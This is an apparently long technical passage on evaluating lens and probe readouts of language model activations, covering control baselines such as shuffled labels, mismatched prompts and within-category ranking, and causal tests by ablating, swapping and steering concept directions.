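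*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy, a probe's accuracy on random labels, measures only the probe. Its method, which gets labels by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap, called selectivity, would make it the worst probe in the paper, but another test there pointed the other way. The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption that the model's activations can't help a probe predict random labels.

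Hewitt and Liang's figures support this doubt. The same kind of linear probe scored 71.2% on the control with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with its second. Probe capacity was the same for both layers, so the difference must come from how easily the probe could recognise words in each. Selectivity therefore describes a probe and a representation together, and Hewitt and Liang recommend interpreting probing results this way. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, and argues that this measure doesn't need the tuning that selective probes need.

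A control task can also target a shortcut other than word identity. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a written chain of reasoning will succeed when researchers patch them into a run that answers directly. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control on AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. The average margin was 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Position can't explain these margins, because the shuffle leaves each position's success rate unchanged.

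### What carries over to a lens

Shuffling the expected concepts across prompts changes the scoring but not the lens or its readouts. The new score measures background, or how high those words rank regardless of the prompt. Shuffling doesn't test for memorisation in any of the three lenses. The logit lens and the J-lens are built without concept labels, so they can't memorise them. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's output, so it can learn common outputs without learning the benchmark's answers.

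An untrained model is another common baseline for probes. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors but passed them through recurrent layers with random weights. A linear probe still labelled parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. The probe's selectivity differed much more, at 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on the trained layer, so the untrained network's accuracy probably depended more on recognising individual words. Comparing accuracy alone would miss this difference and suggest that the trained layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang also cite an earlier study by Zhang and Bowman, in which trained models did clearly better when the probes had fewer training examples.

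A researcher can apply the same baseline to a lens, but its usefulness depends on which weights are random. If all the weights are random, the unembedding has no connection to what words mean or how often they occur. The readouts will be gibberish, and their score will be close to that of a shuffled vocabulary, so almost any lens can beat it.

A more demanding version, following Hewitt and Liang's design, keeps the trained embedding and unembedding, randomises the layers between them, and fits a new J-lens to the result. Shuffling each layer's existing weights instead of drawing new ones would also preserve their sizes. If "Mars" still ranked high, it would probably be because its vector resembles those of words in the prompt, such as "planet".

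Randomising the layers destroys the defaults and associations that training stored in them, along with any computation of Mars. Any of those defaults or associations could have produced the original rank, so a low score on the randomised network wouldn't show that the trained one computes Mars.

### The same concept on the wrong prompts

A mismatched-prompt control keeps the trained model and checks how high each concept ranks on prompts where nobody expects it. Let $r_{ij}$ be the rank of prompt $i$'s concept in the readout for prompt $j$. With $N$ prompts, the two scores are

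$$\text{MRR}_{\text{true}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{r_{ii}}, \qquad \text{MRR}_{\text{mismatched}} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\frac{1}{r_{ij}}$$

A set of 50 prompts gives 2,450 mismatched pairs. The model doesn't have to run again, because each readout already ranks the whole vocabulary.

Here are invented scores for two lenses:

| | True pairings | Mismatched pairings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
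| Lens A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Lens B | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

Lens A has the higher raw score, but most of that score would remain whichever prompt the model read. Lens B provides more prompt-specific evidence. Suppose, for example, that with lens A, 30% of the concepts rank first on every prompt and the rest never rank high on the wrong prompt. The first group contributes 0.30 to both the true-prompt score and the wrong-prompt score. The other 70% supply the remaining 0.10 of the true-prompt score, so they average $0.10/0.70 \approx 0.14$. If 2% of concepts rank first on every prompt with lens B, the others average $0.23/0.98 \approx 0.23$. In this example, lens B is better on the concepts whose ranks depend on the prompt.

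The difference can miss an individual concept that the model computed. A word that ranks first on every prompt has no room to rise, so its difference is zero whether or not the model computed the concept. In this case, the lens provides no evidence either way.

Both scores must treat layers the same way. A researcher should also drop pairs in which the concept belongs to both prompts, such as two questions that have France as an intermediate step, because these pairs would make the baseline too high.

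Gurnee and colleagues used a baseline of this kind when they told a model to keep two things in mind while copying a sentence. At tokens where one of them was in the J-lens's top ten, they checked how often the other was there. The rate was 46% for two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, and 9% for a concept and an arithmetic answer. For the baseline, they measured the second item on a different prompt that gave only its instruction, and got 53% and 29%. Some of the gap between 46% and 9% therefore doesn't come from holding two items at once. But the fall from 29% to 9% suggests that the calculation kept the other concept out of the readout, while the smaller fall from 53% to 46% suggests that the two concepts had little effect on each other.

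Mismatched prompts control for the score a concept gets regardless of the prompt, but they can fail to control for word associations. "Mars" probably ranks lower on a question about rain than on one about planets, even if the model never computes which planet the question refers to. Ruling this out requires mismatched prompts on the same topic, or wrong concepts from the same category.

### Ranking within a category

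Words from one category often rise together in a readout's ranking. When Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a list of animals, the J-lens showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean" after the model had read only "shark". They then used lists of 80 words from a single category, and counted a word as present if it reached the top 25 at any layer in a middle band. Nearly the whole category was present within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. With lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words already read were present at a time. A hit for "whale" in an animal list is therefore weak evidence that the list has mentioned whales.

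One control is to rank "Mars" only against the other seven planets. A lens that detects only the topic would then have the expected MRR of 0.34 calculated earlier, so a clearly higher score shows that the lens detects more than the topic.

Numbers are a good case for this control because a readout can easily contain a number near the right one. In one example from Gurnee and colleagues, the model silently counted the characters in a line of 40. The J-lens showed "forty", but also 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". They measured how often the highest-ranked number token matched the true count. On Claude Opus 4.5, the match rate ranged from 14% to 56%, depending on how they worded the instruction. A score that accepted any number would have hidden most of these errors.

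Even when a readout favors one item over others in the same category, it may only reflect how common the words are. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They compared how the J-lens and the model's output ranked ten candidates just before the model named its choice. Across 14 categories, the two rankings were usually highly correlated. The topic can't explain this, because all the candidates in a category share it. But "soccer" is a more common word than the names of most other sports, and could rank high in both lists for that reason alone. A stricter test would compare trials in which the model chose different sports.

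For the planets, the stricter test is to cross two prompts with two names. These are invented lens scores:

| Prompt | Mars | Neptune | Mars's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| the color of the planet eighth from the Sun is | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Mars wins on both prompts, so a rank score counts the second prompt as a miss. But its lead shrinks by 3 points when "fourth" becomes "eighth":

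$$\Delta = [s_4(\text{Mars}) - s_4(\text{Neptune})] - [s_8(\text{Mars}) - s_8(\text{Neptune})] = 4 - 1 = 3$$

A constant preference for Mars cancels out of $\Delta$, and so does anything that raises both names equally on one prompt. The cancellation is exact only if normalisation divides the two activations by the same amount. The remaining difference is a response to the word that distinguishes the prompts, though this response could still come from a stored link between "fourth planet" and "Mars".

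### Subtracting the average activation

A researcher can also remove the background before ranking by subtracting the layer's average activation, applying the lens to the difference, and leaving out any final bias. This ranks words only by their prompt-specific scores. In the earlier invented example, it moves "Mars" from third place to first on its own prompt, and "water" from second to joint last on the rain prompt.

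The result of subtracting an average depends on which prompts go into it. An average over ordinary text removes the general advantage of common words but leaves everything related to planets. An average over the test prompts also removes what they have in common, including the effects of a shared template, but it can remove part of the concept too. If a share $q$ of the prompts involve Mars, the average contains that fraction of the Mars signal, and subtracting it leaves $1 - q$ of the signal. With Mars in 10 of 50 prompts, a fifth of the signal would disappear.

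The larger swings of words with long lens vectors need a separate correction. Dividing each word's deviation by its standard deviation $\sigma_w$ would put the swings on one scale:

$$z(w) = \frac{s(w) - \bar{s}(w)}{\sigma_w}$$

Here $\bar{s}(w)$ is the word's average score over the comparison prompts. Estimating $\sigma_w$ requires many comparison prompts, because a word whose score barely varied in a small sample would get a huge $z$ from a slight rise. Neither correction removes words that score highly because they appear in the prompt or are associated with words in it.

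### The same text under two questions

A minimal pair can test for associations by keeping the words the same and changing whether the model needs the concept. For example, both prompts could ask for the Eiffel Tower's height and its country's capital, label the questions A and B, and end with an instruction to answer one of them, so that the prompts differ by a single letter. This is stricter than putting only one question in each prompt, because the words "capital" and "country" might raise the rank of "France" on their own.

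If "France" ranked higher when the model had to name the capital, the words shared by both prompts couldn't be the reason. Equal ranks would be harder to interpret, because the model might have worked out both answers before it reached the final letter and so could have computed France in both cases. Mazaheri's comparison also controlled for shared words, by including the same table of languages in both prompts, and still found a difference.

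In paired-question experiments, Gurnee and colleagues gave a model the same passage after one of two questions. One asked it to predict the next word, which required sensitivity to some property of the text, such as its tense. The other asked it to name the property. The researchers then counted the positions in the passage where the property's name ranked in the J-lens's top ten.

"Past" never appeared when the model only had to continue a passage set in the past, but it did when the question was about when the events took place. The part-of-speech example showed the same pattern, with "adjective" going from no positions to three. So did one example each for dialect, register, tone and grammatical number: the property's name appeared at few or no positions when the model was asked for the next word, and at several when it was asked about the property. The model's predictions were consistent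 with the property every time. For instance, it continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", although the name of the dialect was hardly readable.

The passage is identical in both conditions, so it can't explain the difference by itself, but the wording of the question could. One check would be to mention parts of speech in both questions but require an answer about them in only one. Another would be to keep the question and use a passage that leads to a noun. If "adjective" still ranked as high, the readout would reflect the question rather than the text.

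A counting experiment by Gurnee and colleagues comes closer to testing for an intermediate result. They gave a model eleven passages with regular line breaks and asked it to continue the text, give the length of a line, or give the first letter of that length written as a word. In their main example, no numbers appeared in the J-lens's top three when the model continued the text. Numbers appeared there at 20 positions when it had to report the length, and at more positions when it had to give the first letter.

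In that last case, the model answered "F" and never wrote a number, so the readings weren't just its upcoming answer. However, any two-digit number or number word counted, and a question about length could make numbers in general rank higher. The true length was 46, so a same-category control would check whether "46" outranked "45" and "47".

Another of their experiments measured how far an instruction alone can move a readout. They showed a model JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was in Python. They ran similar tests for tense, part of speech and capitalisation, with 24 texts for each property. The instruction typically raised the J-lens readout for the name of the imagined property by several standard deviations. They also trained a linear probe for the real property and removed the part that a few lens vectors could account for. The instruction moved this probe by no more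 than about one standard deviation, while texts that really had the property moved it by three to six.

"Python" can therefore become readable even though the model has not found any Python in the text. This is an extreme case because the instruction named the property, but it shows why a minimal pair has to keep both the wording of the question and the passage constant.

### Right answers and wrong answers

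If a lens detects a computation that the model needs, the expected concept should rank higher on questions that the model answers correctly. The earlier formula for pass@k gives the size of the gap. Suppose that the model computes the concept on a share $c_R$ of the questions it gets right and a share $c_W$ of those it gets wrong. With $s$ and $f$ as before (the hit rates with and without the computation), the gap is

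$$\text{pass@}k_R - \text{pass@}k_W = (c_R - c_W)(s - f)$$

With the invented values $c_R = 0.9$, $c_W = 0.4$, $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.3$, the lens finds the concept on 75% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones. If the lens ranked the word equally often with or without the computation, $s$ would equal $f$ and this 25-point gap would disappear.

The formula assumes that $s$ and $f$ are the same for right and wrong answers, which is unlikely if some concepts are more famous than others. Models probably do better on questions about France than on questions about Bhutan, and "France" probably has a higher background score too. That alone could produce a gap. Comparing right and wrong answers that involve the same concept would avoid most of the problem.

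The gap between $c_R$ and $c_W$ can be small even when the lens works, because the model can identify Mars and then get its colour wrong, or reach "red" directly from the wording without identifying Mars.

Researchers can't make this comparison if they discard the failures, as the R-lens post did for two of its sets and Liu and colleagues did for their multi-hop questions. Keeping the failures as a separate group would take little extra work, but a strong model may produce too few of them. Gurnee and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on multi-hop questions, so they would need harder questions or a weaker model.

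### Why these controls cannot show use

Suppose "Mars" ranks high on its own prompt and low on others, ranks above the other planets, stays high after subtracting the average, falls when the question no longer requires it, and ranks higher when the model answers correctly. Passing all these tests would be good evidence that the activation encodes Mars and fairly good evidence that the model derived it from the input, but it would not establish that later layers use it.

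Two networks could have the same unembedding and identical layers up to layer 40, but differ in how they reach the answer "red". In the first, the later layers turn the Mars direction into "red", while in the second they don't use that direction and get "red" from a stored link with "fourth planet". Mars is therefore a computed intermediate only in the first network, even though both give the same answers. Their activations at layer 40 are also the same on every prompt, so the logit lens gives the same readouts there, and every control that uses those readouts gives the same result for both networks.

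The J-lens complicates the argument a little, because its matrix depends on the later layers. If the second network never used the Mars direction, its lens would probably be different. But the network could use the direction in ordinary text about Mars and fail to use it only on questions about the planet's colour. Such questions are so rare in the thousand texts used to compute the average that the two lenses would be nearly identical.

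The same problem appears in a real model in the earlier experiment with Spanish passages, where a swap changed the language the model named but not the language it wrote in. "Spanish" would probably have outranked "French" and "German" in all four tasks, so it would have passed a same-category control even in the two tasks where the swap had almost no effect.

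## Do concepts that read out well also drive the model's answer?

To find out whether later layers use "Mars", a researcher has to change the activation and check what happens to "red". The usual edits are ablation, swapping and steering, which can lead to different conclusions about the same concept.

### Editing the Mars activation

Suppose that at some middle layer, the activation above "is" contains 5 units of the Mars lens vector and 1 unit of the Neptune lens vector. Suppose also that both vectors have length 1, their cosine similarity is 0.6, and the rest of the activation is at right angles to both. The activation's inner product is then $5 + 0.6 \times 1 = 5.6$ with the Mars vector and $0.6 \times 5 + 1 = 4$ with the Neptune vector.

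Ablation subtracts the whole 5.6 along the Mars vector. Because the two vectors overlap, this also lowers Neptune's score by $0.6 \times 5.6 = 3.36$.

For a swap, with the two lens vectors as the columns of a matrix $V$, and $V^{+}$ for its pseudoinverse, the edit is

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $c = (5, 1)$ holds the amounts of the Mars and Neptune vectors, and $\sigma$ swaps them, so the edited activation contains 1 unit of Mars and 5 of Neptune. Steering adds a multiple of one vector, $h' = h + \alpha v$, without removing anything.

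| Edit | Mars score | Neptune score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Ablate Mars | 0 | 0.64 |
| Swap Mars and Neptune | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Steer towards Neptune, with α = 3 | 7.4 | 7.0 |

Steering by 3 units leaves Mars ahead, since adding Neptune also raises Mars by 1.8.

If "red" stays likely after a researcher ablates the Mars direction, later layers didn't depend on that direction, at least not where it was removed. If "red" loses most of its probability, either the direction mattered or the edit damaged the computation more generally. The researcher can roughly estimate how much damage an edit of that size does by ablating Neptune instead, or by removing an equal amount along a random direction.

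A swap tests a more specific prediction, that the answer should change to "blue" and not just become less likely. Damage alone would rarely produce the right new answer. But blue is a common colour, so one success could be luck. Several swaps with different expected answers would be more convincing.

If steering towards Neptune produces "blue", later layers can turn Neptune into its colour. But in the unedited run, they may have produced "red" in another way.

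Where the edit is made also matters. Gurnee and colleagues make their swaps at every token position and across a band of layers. If they edited only one position in one layer, a later layer could recompute Mars from "fourth" and "planet".

### Swaps and ablations in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues tested 50 two-hop prompts by swapping the model's representation of the intermediate concept for that of a random one from the same category. The answer that fits the new concept became the top prediction in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is good evidence that the models use these concepts, because just disrupting the computation would rarely produce that particular answer. The failures are harder to interpret, since the model may have reached the original answer without the intermediate concept, or the swap may have changed too little of the representation.

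Another experiment tested which part of a concept's representation affects the answer. For 90 two-hop prompts, the researchers derived a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations from other prompts that imply the same intermediate and subtracting the average over all intermediates. They then split this direction into a combination of 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part explained only about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it redirected 61% of the answers, about as many as swapping the raw lens vectors (60%). Swapping the remainder redirected 28%, and this fell to 6% when the lens part was held at its original values. Most of the remainder's effect therefore came from later layers writing the concept back into lens directions.

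So most of what a probe could read about the intermediate had little influence on the answer, while the small part that the J-lens reads strongly influenced it. This is stronger evidence for the J-lens than any readout score.

Ablation gave similar results. On multi-hop tasks, removing J-lens vectors changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing the other lenses' vectors. In a broader test on Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, except those for words among the model's top ten predictions, to avoid deleting the answer itself. The heaviest ablation reduced accuracy on the multi-hop prompts from near-perfect to near zero, but hardly affected multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification or finding an answer in a passage. Ablation hurt performance on school maths problems much less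 when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps replaced some of the internal ones.

The strength of a readout also helps predict whether a swap will work. Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country for another, such as France for China, and applied the same swap to questions about the country's capital, language and continent. They did the same with months, animals and number words. The expected answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Country swaps redirected 42 of 48 answers, while number-word swaps redirected none of 48. Countries also had the highest cosine similarity between the activation and the concept's lens vector before any edit, and number words had the lowest. The models may compute with small numbers outside the lens directions, or represent them in directions that don't match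 those tokens' lens vectors.

Whether an edit works can also depend on the task, as with the Spanish passages. In the line-length experiment, swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties changed the reported length from 46 to 65 and the first letter of the length from F to S. When the model was just continuing the text, the same swap did not affect where it broke the line. The model must have tracked the length there too, but apparently not in the directions the lens reads.

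The role of a concept can also change with depth. In an experiment with 63 items, Gurnee and colleagues compared naming a concept with avoiding mentioning it. The model needed the concept's J-lens vector in earlier layers to avoid the word. It didn't need the vector there to name the concept, but did need it in late layers. As a control, they ablated another concept from the same category to check whether any similar edit would have the same effect. A readout score that accepts a hit at any layer gives the same credit at both depths, although the model may be using the concept for different purposes.

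### When a readable concept has no effect

The argument for testing separately whether a model uses a concept goes back at least to amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. They removed a property from a model's activations and measured how much the model's behaviour changed. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, credit that work with showing that a probe's accuracy need not match the importance of the property it detects. Several studies from 2026 find the same mismatch in newer models, in different places.

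Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, studied six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints during training and on four kinds of task. Linear probes for the target property had an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every model size from the first checkpoint, after 1,000 training steps. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activation and compared the change in the right answer's score with the change from adding random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random average. In four of the other five, the effect was negative, meaning that pushing towards the right answer made it less likely.

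During training, the activations came to contain much more of the probe's direction, up to 57 times as much in the largest model. At the final checkpoint, the edit's effect in the three largest models was still at most 0.11% of that amount.

The study is less informative about when concepts start to affect the model's answer. Its title describes representations that become causal after they become readable, but the only significant positive effect, in the largest model at step 8,000, had vanished by step 16,000. About two of the 48 comparisons would fall outside the range by chance. At the first checkpoint, the three largest models' outputs hardly separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.52 to 0.57), so a probe that succeeds almost perfectly at that stage is probably detecting something simple in the prompt's wording. Xun edited only one layer at a time, though stronger edits there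 made no difference. The results do show that the best direction for reading a property can be a very poor one for steering the model.

The best layer for reading a concept can also differ from the best layer for steering it. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested this with emotions in three models that take text, sound and images.

| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering | Correlation across layers |
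|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

Steering Qwen towards joy at layer 27 raised the probability of joy, as judged by a separate classifier, by only 0.02, the same as steering in a random direction. Steering at four earlier layers together raised it by 0.55. Wang and colleagues describe this as a 26-fold gap, but it compares four edits with one. Steering at layer 18 alone raised it by 0.15, about 7 times the effect at layer 27. Layer 27 is also the last layer (the count starts from zero), so no later layer could act on the edit. The last column gives the correlation between probe accuracy and steering effect across layers. The correlations are moderate and positive, which suggests that probe accuracy gives some indication of where steering works but is a poor guide to the exact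 layer.

A model may use a concept at one token position and not at another where it is equally readable, which is a more serious problem for readout benchmarks. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave Gemma-3-4B-it questions such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The J-lens showed "Texas" above "Dallas" and again above the last word, shortly before "Austin" appeared there. Swapping the state or country at the city's name could redirect 92–98% of answers, but edits at the last word showed that the model did not use the state or country there. If the same is true of "Mars", its high rank above "is" could be left over from a step the model took at an earlier word. Benchmarks that read each prompt at one position would count that rank as a full success.

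Gurnee and colleagues' two-hop swaps can't rule this out. The swaps changed all positions at once, so they show only that the model uses the concept somewhere in the prompt.

### Saying the concept instead of using it

Even an edit that changes the output may not change it in the right way. Wang and Reid compared recovery and editing on three Mamba models, a transformer (Pythia) and a hybrid of the two designs (Nemotron). Besides swaps, they tried what they call sign-guarded steering. A swap can lower the new concept's score if the activation already contains more of the new concept than of the old one. With $a$ and $b$ for the unit lens vectors of the old and new concepts, their alternative always moves from old to new:

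$$h' = h + |\langle h, a\rangle|\,(b - a)$$

The table's middle columns show the number of two-hop prompts, out of 90. The last two columns show the share of trials in which the new concept entered the top five when the model had to name it.

| Model | Right answer before editing | Swap gave the requested answer | Named after a swap | Named after sign-guarded steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 19 | 5 | 61% | 75% |
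| Mamba-1 2.8B | 20 | 6 | 19% | 96% |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 25 | 7 | 34% | 99% |
| Mamba-3 1.5B | 27 | 6 | 28% | 93% |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 49 | 15 | 21% | 100% |

On the two-hop prompts, the steered models often gave the new concept itself as their answer, so the near-perfect results in the last column overstate how well the edits controlled the answer. If an edit replaces Einstein with Newton and the question asks for a first name, the right answer is "Isaac", not "Newton". On the Mars prompt, the equivalent failure would be to answer "Neptune" instead of "blue". An experiment that only checks whether the new concept appears in the output would count both failures as successes.

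Recovery scores were also a poor guide to which models would respond to swaps. Pythia's J-lens recovered intermediates better than both older lenses, but only 5 swaps gave the requested answer. On Nemotron, the J-lens beat the logit lens on just one of the six sets of prompts, yet swaps worked more often than on any other model in the table. This is partly because most of these models answered fewer than a third of the prompts correctly to begin with, but that doesn't explain all of it. In Mamba-2, the lens on the recurrent state (the memory carried from token to token) scored 0.557 on the multihop set, compared with 0.475 for the residual stream, but changing that state in an earlier version of the edit redirected only 1 answer in 90.

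*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports a different split in Huginn-0125. When the researchers edited a concept the model had come up with itself, the model named the replacement 98% of the time, but it named a concept injected from outside in none of 97 trials. So a failed injection doesn't show that the model can't use its own concepts in the same directions.

### Why one direction works on some prompts and not others

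Shafran and Geva offer a way to break down these failures. Let $p$ be the model's probabilities over the vocabulary, and let $r$ be a vector with a 1 for each word that expresses the target and a 0 for all others, so that $r^\top p$ is the total probability of those words. A small edit $v$ changes the output scores by about $J_h v$, where $J_h$ is the Jacobian for this particular prompt. Softmax turns this into a change in probability equal to a covariance, which splits into three factors:

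$$\Delta(r^\top p) \approx \text{Cov}_p(r,\, J_h v) = \underbrace{\sigma_p(J_h v)}_{\text{capacity}} \;\underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}} \;\underbrace{\text{Corr}_p(r,\, J_h v)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

Here $\sigma_p$ is a standard deviation over the vocabulary, weighted by $p$. Capacity measures how much the edit changes the output overall, and alignment measures whether the change favours the target words over others.

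Responsiveness depends only on the total probability $P$ that the model already gives the target words, and equals $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$. It is 0.5 when $P$ is 0.5, 0.03 when $P$ is 0.001, and 0.14 when $P$ is 0.98. On the Mars prompt, a small push towards "blue" may therefore have little effect just because the model was almost certain of "red".

Shafran and Geva tested this on Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, with 50 concepts and 16,000 passages of web text. They compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Steering had 84% less effect when capacity was low, and 95% less when responsiveness was low, than when all three factors were high. When alignment was low, steering could make the target words less likely. For very small edits, the effect equals the product of the three factors, so part of this result was guaranteed. The useful finding is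 that larger, realistic edits follow the same pattern.

They also searched for the direction that would raise a concept's words most on each prompt. In most of the models, a concept's best directions on two different prompts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A direction found on another prompt had less than 10% of the alignment of the prompt's own best direction in early layers and at most 40% in later ones.

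This is a problem for any fixed direction, including a lens vector, which averages over many texts. The same Mars vector could have a strong effect on one prompt and almost none on another, even if "Mars" ranked equally high on both. But the most efficient direction for raising a word isn't necessarily the one in which the model represents the concept, so low similarity between the best steering directions doesn't show that the model represents Mars differently on every prompt.

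Restricting a probe can increase its direction's effect on the model without much loss of readability. Shafran and Geva trained probes that could use only the 128 directions with the highest average capacity. Median steering performance improved by 17% (Llama) to 118% (Gemma), while median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. The ordinary probes had evidently relied on directions that helped them classify but had little effect on the rest of the model.

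### Can the interventions mislead?

Since lens vectors come from average effects on the output, removing them should change the output more than removing vectors chosen in other ways, which accounts for some of the J-lens's success in ablations. In the linear approximation behind the lens, ablating Mars changes the score of a word $w$ by

$$\Delta s(w) = -\frac{\langle h, v_{\text{Mars}}\rangle\,\langle v_w, v_{\text{Mars}}\rangle}{\|v_{\text{Mars}}\|^2}$$

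For "Mars" itself, this is the entire score. For "red", it depends on the overlap between the two lens vectors. With the invented inner product of 5.6 from before and an overlap of 0.2, "red" would lose about 1.1 points. If it actually lost 5 points, the other 3.9 would reflect what the later layers do with Mars on this prompt beyond their average behaviour.

The twofold difference between lenses in the ablation test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The objection applies less to swaps, because swapping the intermediate took effect at a different depth from swapping the answer.

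The construction doesn't guarantee a large effect either. Zahedi and colleagues pushed the activation at the last token towards another question's answer. At layers 7 to 9, the logit lens's direction made that answer the top prediction every time, while the J-lens's direction did so for at most 7% of items. The J-lens had the larger effect when they swapped one country for another at the country's name. At layer 20, its swap redirected 73% of questions about capitals, compared with 2% for the logit lens. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that the logit lens's direction makes the model say a word immediately, while the J-lens's direction supplies a concept that the model can use at later tokens. Which lens has the larger causal effect therefore depends on what the edit is meant to do.

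An edit may also produce an activation that the model would never produce by itself. After a swap on the Mars prompt, the activation contains Neptune while the prompt still contains "fourth", and we may learn little about the model's normal behaviour from its response to that combination. Large steering strengths make this problem worse. In Shafran and Geva's experiments, as long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. In some models, stronger edits also raised the probability of other tokens, but the text was no longer fluent.

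Even a small edit can mislead if it activates a dormant pathway, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in 2023. Suppose that an activation has a direction $a$ that differs between planets but that no later layer reads, and a direction $b$ that strongly affects the answer but normally has the same value for every planet. Both have length 1 and are at right angles. A researcher now copies the component along $v = (a + b)/\sqrt{2}$ from a Neptune prompt into the Mars prompt. If the two activations differ only by $\delta$ along $a$, the edit is

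$$h' - h = \langle \delta a,\, v\rangle\, v = \frac{\delta}{2}(a + b)$$

This moves $b$ by $\delta/2$ and may change the answer, although $b$ carries no information about planets in normal use. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the model uses $v$ to keep track of the planet.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers some explanations that everyone would want to accept. They also attributed the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their method. They seem right that an edit along a mixed direction isn't automatically misleading, since networks may well spread a variable over several directions. The original warning still matters when the only evidence is one successful edit. It then helps to check whether each part of the edited direction varies with the concept in ordinary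 runs, and whether the edited values stay within the normal range.

A failed edit is often harder to interpret than a successful one. If the model represents Mars along several directions, removing one may change nothing. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports a case where ablating a single direction had no effect but ablating ten did. In Ouro-2.6B, which passes its activations through the same layers four times, each pass tends to rebuild the original concept, so an edit has to be applied in every remaining pass too.

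The edit may also miss the model's own representation. On prompts that asked for a word's opposite or its French translation, J-lens swaps in Gemma worked at most 1% of the time. Copying the whole activation from a prompt with the other word worked 80% of the time for opposites and 88% for translations. The information was in the activation and the model used it, but the swap didn't change it. Copying the whole activation gives a useful upper limit for the swap. If the copy fails too, the researcher has probably edited the wrong place.

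### Scoring readouts and interventions together

A study that reports both kinds of result can still hide how they relate. Suppose that a researcher tests 100 two-hop prompts and finds a pass@10 of 65% and a swap success rate of 50%. Here is one way in which the invented results could combine:

| | Swap redirects the answer | Swap fails |
|---|---|---|
| Concept in the top ten | 45 | 20 |
| Concept not in the top ten | 5 | 30 |

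Swaps work for 69% of the concepts that the lens shows and 14% of those it doesn't, so a concept's appearance in the lens is evidence that swapping it will work. But the table could have the same totals if readability and swap success were unrelated, with about 33 prompts in the top left cell. Only results for each prompt can distinguish these two cases. The researcher also has to attempt swaps on low-ranked concepts, or the second row will be empty.

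The controls from the previous section also apply to this table. If we count a hit only when "Mars" outranks the other planets, and a swap only when it has a larger effect than a random edit of equal size, the concepts in the top left cell are much better candidates for computed intermediates.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2025, scores methods on causal evidence. In one of its two tracks, a method has to locate a variable inside a model. The evaluation then replaces the variable's value with the value from another input and checks whether the output changes as a specified causal model predicts. For example, a method that locates Mars succeeds only if replacing Mars with Neptune changes the answer to "blue". The best method in that track was distributed alignment search, which trains a direction or subspace to make such replacements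 succeed. Features from sparse autoencoders, which many researchers use to find readable concepts, did no better than individual neurons.

A benchmark like this needs a causal model in advance, which auditors usually don't have. Intervening at every layer and token position also takes a lot of compute. Testing one swap separately at 60 layers and 15 token positions takes 900 extra runs of the model, while a single run is enough to rank the whole vocabulary at all 900 places. It therefore makes sense to use readouts to choose which concepts to test first.

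## What does a poor readout score show?

Suppose "Mars" never ranks higher than 4,000th in the readouts at the word "is". The model may have no representation of Mars at that position, or it may represent Mars in a form that the lens can't read. A concept can also score poorly because the vocabulary has no single token for it, which is true of "photosynthesis" but not "Mars". The score looks the same in every case, but only a missing representation would tell us anything about how the model reached "red".

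Even if Mars were absent at one position, it could still be present at another. In the question about Dallas, Gemma-3-4B-it used the concept of the state at the city's name but not at the last word, so a model can finish using a concept before the position that a researcher reads.

### Information that the lens does not show

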